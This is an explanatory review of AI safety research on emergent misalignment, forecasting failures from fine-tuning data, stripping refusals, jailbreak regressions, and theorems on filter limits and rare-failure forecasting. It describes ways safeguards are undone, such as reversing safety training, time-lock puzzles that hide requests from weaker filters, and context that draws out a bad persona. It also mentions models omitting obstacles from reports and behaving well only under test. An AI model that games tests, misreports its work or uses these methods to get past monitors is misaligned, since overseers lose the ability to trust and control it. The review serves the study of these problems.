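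Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on something new, is a possible rival explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that forgetting may be entangled with the effect, and the weakened safety features that Vetter and colleagues found would fit this. But forgotten safety training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model on 200 harmless examples. That is very little data for relearning good behaviour from scratch, but it could be enough to shift the model from one existing character towards another.

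If the persona comes from pretraining text, changing that text might prevent the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by varying the discussion of AI in pretraining data across four models. It reports that the changes lowered misalignment before fine-tuning, but all four models still became emergently misaligned when fine-tuned on each of three datasets of bad advice. This is evidence against the idea that models learn the persona mainly from text about misbehaving AI, but not against Vetter and colleagues' suggestion that they learn it from stories about villains in general, since those stories are far more common and would be much harder to remove.

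### Why the effect sometimes fails to appear

The persona account explains what changes inside a misaligned model, but not why the same kind of data affects some models but not others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Across the models, size and severity had a correlation of 0.67, so in a simple linear fit, size accounts for about 45% of the variation in severity.

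The paper suggests that the effect may not appear reliably in models below a certain size, but smaller models can still show it. *Activation Oracles* (2025), a study of tools for reading models' internal activity, reports that Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points) after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. This was the only clear case among six combinations of model and dataset. Half of each dataset was ordinary chat, which the researchers believe suppressed the effect in the other five.

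Misalignment also depends on the amount and intensity of training. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so in most cases a developer can avoid the misalignment by stopping training early, and still keep over 90% of task performance. Customers who fine-tune through a company's service often can't inspect the model partway through. For them, the paper recommends a lower learning rate, which makes the change to the weights at each step smaller. Lowering the rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

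These results make it harder to list dangerous datasets. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* argues that many claims about which data cause the effect don't account for settings such as the learning rate. Two experimenters could use the same examples with different settings and reach opposite conclusions about whether the data are harmful.

The published datasets are also a selective sample. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collected 49 training data files from research on the effect and closely related behaviour, and earlier studies had reported that 41 of them caused the effect. Researchers built most of these files to produce misalignment, so 84% is not an estimate of how often fine-tuning goes wrong. The paper's experiments use 13 of the 49, chosen partly because they were the most blatant versions available. For 12 of the 13, it compares the misaligned model with one trained on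 the same prompts with good answers.

### Forecasts made from the training data

Wang and colleagues could use the toxic persona feature to tell aligned models from misaligned ones, and it sometimes revealed a problem before the models' sampled answers did. But its activity can be measured only once training has begun.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether the effect can be predicted from the data alone. They fine-tuned 17 models, using 32 datasets in all, and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Each forecasting question asked whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failure more common. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The researchers reserved the five most capable models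 and some of the datasets for the test questions, to imitate forecasting for a new model from experience with weaker ones.

They scored the forecasts in two main ways. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing earns 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the failure appeared and 0 otherwise:

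$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The failure appeared in about 22% of test cases, so a forecaster who knew only that rate and always answered 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17.

Leading language models did badly when asked directly, although emergent misalignment had been public knowledge for over a year. Across 17 of them, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Models that forecast the results of their own fine-tuning did worse than chance, at 0.448. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that combines four signals:

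- how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, as judged by a language model that reads samples of it
- how strongly the dataset pushes a model towards its worst failure of any kind
- how often the model already chooses the bad answer before fine-tuning

The table compares this forecaster with several alternatives. Inkling is an open model that the researchers fine-tuned on past forecasting questions and their outcomes.

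| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 22% | 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| Inkling, before fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, after fine-tuning | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Four signals with learned weights | 0.801 | 0.134 |

When given the signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the best forecaster, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that answering 22% every time would have scored better. The best forecaster relied almost entirely on the third signal, the dataset's strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour. This fits the persona account, in which the model picks up a bad character and the subject of the training data matters less. The model's own prior behaviour was of little use.

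A developer relying on a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.801 would still make many wrong decisions. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the best forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Suppose it is equally accurate on both outcomes and is applied to 1,000 new cases, of which 220 will develop the failure. It will catch about 153 of those, miss 67, and raise about 236 false alarms, so most of its warnings will be wrong.

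Chen and colleagues tested only one form of training, with 1,000 examples in each dataset, and measured failures with multiple-choice questions. They also used the signals to remove suspicious conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations that passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. This usually reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice test. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

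Forecasters can now predict, well above chance, which datasets are more likely to cause a failure that someone has already named. This is progress in predicting how often failures occur and, in part, what form they take. But a forecaster that must be told which failure to look for would not have suggested, in January 2025, testing a coding model for its views on ruling the world. Chen and colleagues propose forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, including kinds left out of the forecaster's training, but leave this to future work.

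### Refusals undone by very little data

Losing refusals is a different failure from emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning on wrong answers, the version of GPT-4o without refusal training complied with harmful requests but showed no general malice. Wang and colleagues scored it at 7% on their misalignment test, because it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas. A model can lose its refusals and still answer harmless questions normally, so a tester who asks only those may miss the loss.

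Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with very little data. TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt* reports a February 2026 finding by Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft. They took a training method that developers normally use to make models safer and reversed what it rewarded. Over repeated rounds, the models became more willing to produce harmful output, and a single prompt could be enough to start the change. Using one prompt can still involve a lot of training, because a model can answer it many times and receive a score for each answer.

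Training can disable a refusal without changing much, because the refusal can depend so heavily on the first few words of the reply. The Microsoft researchers add that these shifts can leave the model as useful as before. A customer who checks only whether the fine-tuned model still does its job would then see nothing wrong.

The researchers weakened refusals deliberately, and they needed the ability to train the model. Their experiment doesn't measure how often a well-meaning customer will weaken refusals by accident, but it does show that a small dataset doesn't guarantee a small change in safety.

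### Weaker jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2

Developers also change models between releases, which can weaken or strengthen their resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra credits new training techniques for the improvement and says the company also retested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing.

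Despite this gain, OpenAI reported a setback with the next version. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz praised the company for reporting this plainly and described the problem as partly mitigated.

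Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, although they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A model's general behaviour can evidently stay much the same while its resistance to attack declines.

The regressions may have a different cause from emergent misalignment. A new release can differ from the last in many ways, and weaker resistance to jailbreaks is a much narrower change than broadly malicious behaviour. Moving a refusal boundary changes which requests the model should refuse, but it may not remove the weakness, because a jailbreak that disguises a request may still get past the new boundary. A stricter boundary may also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

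The 91.5% figure was measured on GPT-6 Astra's weights, so even a perfect test of that model could not have revealed a weakness that first appeared in GPT-6.2. OpenAI discovered the regressions by testing the new models. Repeating old jailbreaks, as the company did for GPT-6 Astra, can reveal that a known weakness has returned. But new weights may also be vulnerable to inputs that failed against every earlier version, and a list of old jailbreaks would not include those inputs.

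## Proofs that vulnerability cannot be ruled out

Testing a new model against old jailbreaks can't show that it is safe, so several researchers have turned to proofs. Some try to prove that a working jailbreak always exists, and others that no filter or test could rule one out. Most of their theorems are about idealised models, so what they imply for a real model depends on how closely it meets the theorems' assumptions.

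### A harmful component that context can bring out

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P<sub>−</sub>) and one well behaved (P<sub>+</sub>):

$$P(\text{text})=w\,P_-(\text{text})+(1-w)\,P_+(\text{text})$$

The weight *w* is the bad source's share before the model has read anything. It is as if a coin toss picked one of two authors to write the whole text. A reader who doesn't know which author is at work can make a better guess after a few sentences, and the mixture's predictions shift in the same way. After a prompt *s*, Bayes' rule gives

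$$\text{odds of the bad source}=\frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If the bad source is much more likely than the good one to produce a prompt, that prompt increases the bad source's share of the text that follows.

The theorem scores behaviour from −1 to +1 and makes two further assumptions. The bad source's average score must stay below some negative limit γ whatever the prompt. The two sources must also remain distinguishable, so that each new sentence from the bad source supplies on average at least a fixed amount of evidence *d*, measured as a KL divergence. For any small ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

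$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

In the earlier example of preference training, the odds of a harmful reply fell to 1 in 14,700. Suppose a bad source starts with those odds and each sentence of context doubles them. After 13 sentences the odds are 8,192 to 14,700, so the good source still has more weight. After 14 they are 16,384 to 14,700, which gives the bad source just over half the weight, and after 20 it has 98.6%. If training made the bad source about 150 times rarer, it would need 22 sentences instead of 14 to pass half the weight, because the number of sentences needed grows with the logarithm of 1/*w*.

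Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common safeguards. If the developer puts safety instructions at the start of every conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more. If the developer samples *n* replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt has to grow by (ln *n*)/*d* sentences. In the example, choosing the best of 1,000 replies would add ten sentences.

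Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody knows how to extract a bad source from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly in one respect, such as being disagreeable, and prompted the original with the copy's writing. They estimated from their measurements that about three sentences should be enough, and the chat model's behaviour did deteriorate after roughly that many. The estimate of *d* was about five times as large for the chat model as for its base model. They conjecture from this that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

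A real model can violate these assumptions. Treating it as a mixture assumes almost nothing, since any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but requiring one part to behave badly after every possible prompt assumes much more. The "toxic persona" that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o suggests that some models contain something like a bad source, but not that it would persist whatever the context.

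The total evidence a prompt can supply may also be limited. Suppose the first sentence doubles the odds, and each later sentence supplies half as much evidence as the one before. The multipliers are then 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on, and their product never exceeds 4. Odds of 1 in 14,700 would never rise above 1 in 3,675, however long the prompt.

The theorem also treats the user's words and the model's reply as one text from the same source. A chat model receives markers that show who wrote what, and a developer can train it to keep refusing after pages of villainous text from a user. If that training works, the user's text is no longer evidence about how the model will behave. Wolf and colleagues conclude that alignment that weakens a bad behaviour without removing it is unsafe against adversarial prompts. That follows for models that fit their framework. The experiment suggests that Llama 2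 nearly fit it, but a newer model might not.

### Filters weaker than the models they guard

Developers also put safeguard classifiers around a model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on these classifiers in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that reads each prompt and uses much less computation than the model it protects. This condition is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would need as much computation to run and could replace it.

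Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The standard one squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. With *n* = 33 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can skip most of the work. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but for these primes, that exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by 20. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. With large primes and a billion squarings, the puzzle's maker still gets the answer almost at once, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

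In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like random digits to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices, so the attacker uses these digits to make the choices and gets a prompt that reads like any other. The model has time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request, but the filter doesn't. If the filter could tell such prompts from innocent ones, it would have found a faster way to solve the puzzle.

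The theorem therefore assumes that no such shortcut exists. Nobody has proved this, though cryptographers commonly make such assumptions. A quantum computer could break the squaring puzzle, but newer puzzles are based on a problem that may resist quantum computers too. Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the filter may use far more computation than the model. These versions need only more basic cryptography, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

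The theorem shows that some model exists for which every such filter fails, but not that this is true of any model now in use. The model in the proof has to search its prompts for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived. They answer that attackers have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before. In 2016 thieves stole more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

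Existing models have a milder form of the same problem. A filter only as capable as Claude Haiku 4.5 might miss a request written in a cipher that Opus 4.5 could read but Haiku could not. The filter could block any text it can't read, though this would produce some false positives. That remedy wouldn't work in the proof, because the disguised prompts look ordinary.

A similar theorem covers filters that read the model's replies, but it defines harm by a hidden message that no efficient program can detect. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is easy to build wherever harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out blocking plainly written instructions for a weapon. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model's architecture and weights, but their proofs do not support so broad a conclusion for the models people use. The theorem also does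 not cover a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, and the decoded request should leave traces in that activity.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (July 2026) argue, with proof sketches, that the rate of harmful replies must stay above some positive number even when alignment and filtering are combined. They assume that alignment leaves every reply of the original model possible, as the formula for preference training does, and that the filter can consult the model at most *q* times per request before it selects a reply.

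As worded, the claim is too strong, since a filter that always sent a fixed refusal would bring the rate to zero. The claim also requires the filter to release one of the model's own replies, and even then the floor can be negligible. Suppose 10% of the model's replies to a request are harmful and the filter recognises harm perfectly. If the filter can choose from four replies, it must release a harmful one only when all four are harmful, which happens once in 10,000 requests. With 16 replies, this happens once in 10<sup>16</sup> requests. To get a substantial floor, Dutt and colleagues need harm that the filter cannot recognise, which they obtain from a cryptographic construction much like that of Ball and colleagues.

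Dutt and colleagues also measured how often several models behind simple filters gave harmful replies. With the filter that did best overall, the rate for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For the much larger Nemotron-3-Super, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. They describe this as levelling off above zero, although Nemotron's rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries. The filter ranked replies by keywords, and a keyword rule also decided which replies counted as harmful, so the results provide little evidence about a trained classifier. They don't claim that alignment is impossible or that the floors they measured apply to every system.

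### Mistakes that nobody can count in advance

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) ask whether anyone can calculate how many mistakes a model will make in answering a restricted request, rather than whether it will fail. They treat the model as a player in a guessing game who answers a yes-or-no question at each turn and then learns the right answer. The right answers all follow one rule from a known list. The Littlestone dimension of the list is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the questions can force on the best possible player.

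Lists of the same length can have different dimensions. If eight rules cover every combination of yes-or-no answers to three questions, the opponent can make the player wrong all three times, so the dimension is 3. If each of the eight rules instead gives yes for a different one of eight questions and no for the other seven, the player can guess no until its first mistake, which reveals the rule, so the dimension is 1.

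Anyone can work out the dimension of lists this short by hand. In 2017 Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that, if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within a constant factor of the right value for every list. Polynomial time is the usual standard for a practical method. Under the hypothesis, certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, even using random choices.

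Spelda and Stritecky apply this by treating each safe reply as a rule and asking whether a given token belongs to it. The best achievable limit on the model's mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of its safe replies, which no practical method can approximate in general. An attacker who can only send prompts and ask such questions about tokens has the same difficulty, so they can't work out from the safe replies how to break the model predictably. Spelda and Stritecky call this "safety symmetry". They argue that it helps responsible users more than attackers, because users get a safer model while attackers lose a predictable way to misuse it. The symmetry fails when attackers already know the safe replies, or when they have planted training examples that teach the model to comply whenever a trigger word appears.

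The calculation is hard, but it has little to do with harm, because a harmless refusal worded differently from the preferred one contains many "mistakes" in this sense. The proof also concerns the hardest lists, and a real model's list might be an easy one. Attackers don't need to know the dimension either. The successful attacks of 2023 did not depend on calculating it, and the string search of Zou and colleagues broke models without any list of safe replies. Testers can likewise estimate a failure rate by sampling. The symmetry therefore protects a model only against attackers who depend on this calculation.

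### Gödel's theorem and undecidable rules

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) tries to extend this result to the rules an AI system uses to block prompts, and concludes that any such set of rules will let some adversarial prompts through.

His proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem published by Gregory Chaitin in 1974. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than a million bits", which is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts because there are only finitely many shorter programs and each outputs at most one prompt. If a checker could verify a proof of this statement for one of those prompts, a program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order, stop at the first proof the checker accepts,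 and output the prompt it concerns. Storing the number one million takes about 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program of about 10,020 bits outputs a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. Because this is a contradiction, the checker can never verify such a proof.

The argument is mathematically sound, but the truth it shows to be unprovable is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is forbidden. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so Vassilev's proof applies, yet a one-line program can enforce the policy without error.

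Vassilev also gives a version of the proof for real systems, which limit prompt length. The theorem promises a true statement that cannot be proved, but in one branch of this proof the statement about program length is false, and he counts the theorem as satisfied because a false statement has no proof. He is more convincing when he argues informally that there are practically unlimited ways to disguise a request and only a finite set of rules to catch them. He adds that his proof does not show attackers how to construct a successful prompt, and he advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their rules.

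Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, assume a model that can output any finite string. They define an exact guard as a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, and prove that such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether an output breaks it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors, because a programmer could make a guard with finitely many errors exact by adding a list of exceptions.

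A guard algorithm can always check whether a text contains banned phrases, but it cannot always determine whether a program would ever perform a harmful action. Given any computation, one can write a program that runs it and does something harmful only if it finishes. A guard that judged every such program correctly could therefore determine whether any computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

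Amer and colleagues acknowledge that a real model stops at some maximum length, so it has only finitely many possible outputs, and an exact guard exists in principle, even if only as a table too long to build. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a similar distinction: for a fixed finite system, the safety question has a computable answer, but in the worst case it takes too long to compute in practice.

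Their theorem also sets no minimum on the average error. For any fixed distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones at less than that rate. Sometimes a developer can avoid the problem by checking actions instead of text. No method can determine from the code of every program whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that sees each action before it happens and can block it can prevent every deletion. This works only if the developer can list the harmful actions, which is easy for deleting files and much harder for giving dangerous advice.

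### Tests that fit both a safe model and a dangerous one

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues, without any theory of computation, that testing cannot establish what a model has learned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both would give the same results in every test before that date, so no amount of testing could tell them apart. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with any later one.

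The argument applies to any finite set of tests, because there is always a possible model that would pass them all and still do harm in some untested situation. Arvan adds that giving a model good goals doesn't help, because it may have learned a harmful interpretation of them that also fits the tests. He thinks research into models' inner workings has the same limit, since it too yields only finite evidence. He concludes that safety testing gives at best an illusion of safety, and that society will have to treat AI as it treats people, using police, military force and social pressure to deter and correct bad behaviour.

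One objection is that all reasoning from experience has this limit. If a bridge has carried traffic for fifty years, that record is consistent with the bridge being sound, but also with it failing next week. People still reasonably drive across it. Arvan's own remedy has the same limit, since the belief that police deter crime also rests on a finite record of how people have behaved.

Bayes' rule shows what the argument leaves out. Let "late" be the hypothesis that the model passes every test and turns harmful afterwards. A safe model and a late one are both certain to pass, so the results leave their relative probability unchanged:

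$$\frac{P(\text{late}\mid\text{passed})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{passed})}=\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{P(\text{late})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

If there was good reason before testing to think a late-turning model a million times less likely than a safe one, there is still good reason afterwards. The tests also rule out every model that would have failed them, which is most of what people want from a test. Arvan has shown that tests alone cannot establish that a model is safe, but not that a late-turning model is likely.

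Spelda and Stritecky mention a more ambitious defence of induction by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. It relies on methods that track how well other available methods have predicted and learn from their errors. Mathematicians have proved that some of these methods do almost as well in the long run as the best of the others, with a shortfall per prediction that shrinks towards zero. This gives a reason to learn from experience even without a guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

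The best reply on Arvan's behalf is that language models differ from bridges in ways that make hidden failures more probable. Arvan points out that models can recognise when someone is testing them and can behave deceptively, which a bridge cannot do. Developers also train models until they do well on tests, and this favours models that behave well only under test conditions as much as models that always behave well. Attackers deliberately look for inputs that nobody has tested, whereas traffic on a bridge stays much the same from year to year. Schurz's defence doesn't help here, because it concerns average performance over many predictions, and even one catastrophic failure may be unacceptable.

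This reply is persuasive, but it changes the argument. It relies on claims about how developers train models, how models behave under observation and what attackers do. Further evidence, including evidence about a model's inner workings, can strengthen or weaken each of these claims. For example, the experiments on GPT-4o's toxic persona feature gave researchers reason to think that the feature helped cause misalignment. Such findings cannot exclude every late-turning model, but they can make some kinds less likely, and Arvan's logical point doesn't show that they are worthless.

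### From "some input exists" to "someone can find it"

A proof that some input will break a language model does not show whether anyone can find that input with a reasonable amount of effort. Similarly, every combination lock opens for some combination, but the lock is good enough if finding that combination would take a thief more effort than the contents are worth.

In the earlier example, one six-digit number unlocks the model. If each attempt costs a cent, an attacker can try all million numbers for $10,000. If the number had 20 digits, trying every possibility would cost 10<sup>18</sup> dollars, far more than the world's yearly economic output. The same proof shows that both models have a failing input, but this attack threatens only the first.

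If the wording of each refusal reveals how many of the leading digits were right, the attacker can find the digits one at a time, with at most ten attempts for each. Twenty digits then take at most 200 attempts, or two dollars. The failing inputs are as rare as before, but the attack is cheap because each failed attempt helps the attacker choose the next, much as changes in a model's probabilities guided the string searches of 2023.

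The theorems provide little of this information. Wolf and colleagues used prompts only a few sentences long, but generated them with a specially fine-tuned copy of the model under attack. An outsider can make such a copy if the weights are public, but would otherwise need a substitute, which might work less well. Ball and colleagues imagine an attacker that works quickly, but only against a model that decodes hidden puzzles. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed or what resources it would require.

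They do show how those quantities would enter a decision. If a fraction *a* of all conversations come from attackers, an attacker succeeds with probability *s*, and each success does at least *L* of damage, then

$$\text{expected loss per conversation}\;\ge\; a\,s\,L$$

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in a hundred succeeds, and each success does a million dollars of damage. The expected loss is then at least a dollar per conversation, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake with ordinary users. An existence proof shows at most that the attack success rate, *s*, is above zero for an attacker who has the right input. Developers must have people attack the actual model with its safeguards in place to learn whether attackers with a realistic budget succeed one time in a hundred or one in a billion.

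## Forecasting how often a model will fail

A few thousand test queries will reveal a failure that happens once in a hundred replies, but not one that happens once in a billion. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 queries, chosen at random from the kind it will receive after release, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none was (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

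$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

The clean result is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, the testers would need three billion queries without a failure.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that nobody could confirm by testing that life-critical software fails as rarely as it must. Designers of flight controls may aim for less than one failure in a billion hours of operation, which is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, then multiplying the versions' failure rates to get a much lower rate for the whole set. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and they argued that confirming this at such low rates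 would take the same impossible amount of testing.

A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so billions of test queries are at least conceivable. But the developer also needs a way to judge the replies. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a billion replies will produce about a million false alarms, and a single real failure would be hard to find among them.

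### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Two queries can both get refusals in a test even though the model would comply with one of them once in a thousand attempts and with the other once in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this difference, which a count of failures ignores. They measured the elicitation probability of each test query and extrapolated from the highest values:

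1. Draw a set of test queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Find each query's elicitation probability *p*. If the harmful reply is one fixed sentence, multiplying the model's token probabilities gives *p* directly, however small it is. Otherwise, sample many replies and count the harmful ones.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
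4. Take the ten highest scores. The highest of 1,000 is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, the second highest is the level that one in 500 reaches, and so on. Fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of *n*, where one query in *n* reaches the score.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

In symbols, with *c* and *d* taken from the fitted line:

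$$\psi(n)=c\,\ln n+d,\qquad p(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

The two logarithms map probabilities between 0 and 1 onto all the real numbers, so the line can keep rising without predicting a probability above 100%.

In an invented example, the highest elicitation probability is 10<sup>−9</sup> among 100 queries and 10<sup>−6</sup> among 1,000, so −ln *p* falls by a third, from 20.72 to 13.82. If the trend is a straight line on log-log axes, every further tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln *p* by a third of its current value.

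| Queries | −ln *p* | Score ψ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.72 | −3.03 | 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 1,000 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 100,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Testers who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast for a million queries includes one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement had been 10<sup>−7</sup> instead of 10<sup>−6</sup>, that rate would be 0.05%, about 33 times lower. The actual method fits ten scores from a single set of queries, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

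The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this kind of plot. A model's scores may not belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues support the assumption that they do with a loose analogy to the regular way a model's error falls during pretraining, so the main way to test it is to check whether the forecasts come true.

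The same line gives two other quantities. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit one. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, that chance is about 63%.

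### How accurate the extrapolations were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information. They measured how likely four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both) were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they also extrapolated from a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

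The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, which suggests that a few very bad misses pulled up the average. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The line was too low 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time, so typical queries are evidently a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

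A single fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful output because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of whether any query would produce such replies more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

They also forecast misbehaviour that no attacker had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a company might give a sales or medical assistant, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-protecting answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. When no instructions in the test set had produced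 such an answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 14 and 18 points.

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about a factor of 1,000. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extending the line by a factor of a million, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues think their method could extrapolate that far, but checking this would require measuring the elicitation probabilities of a billion queries.

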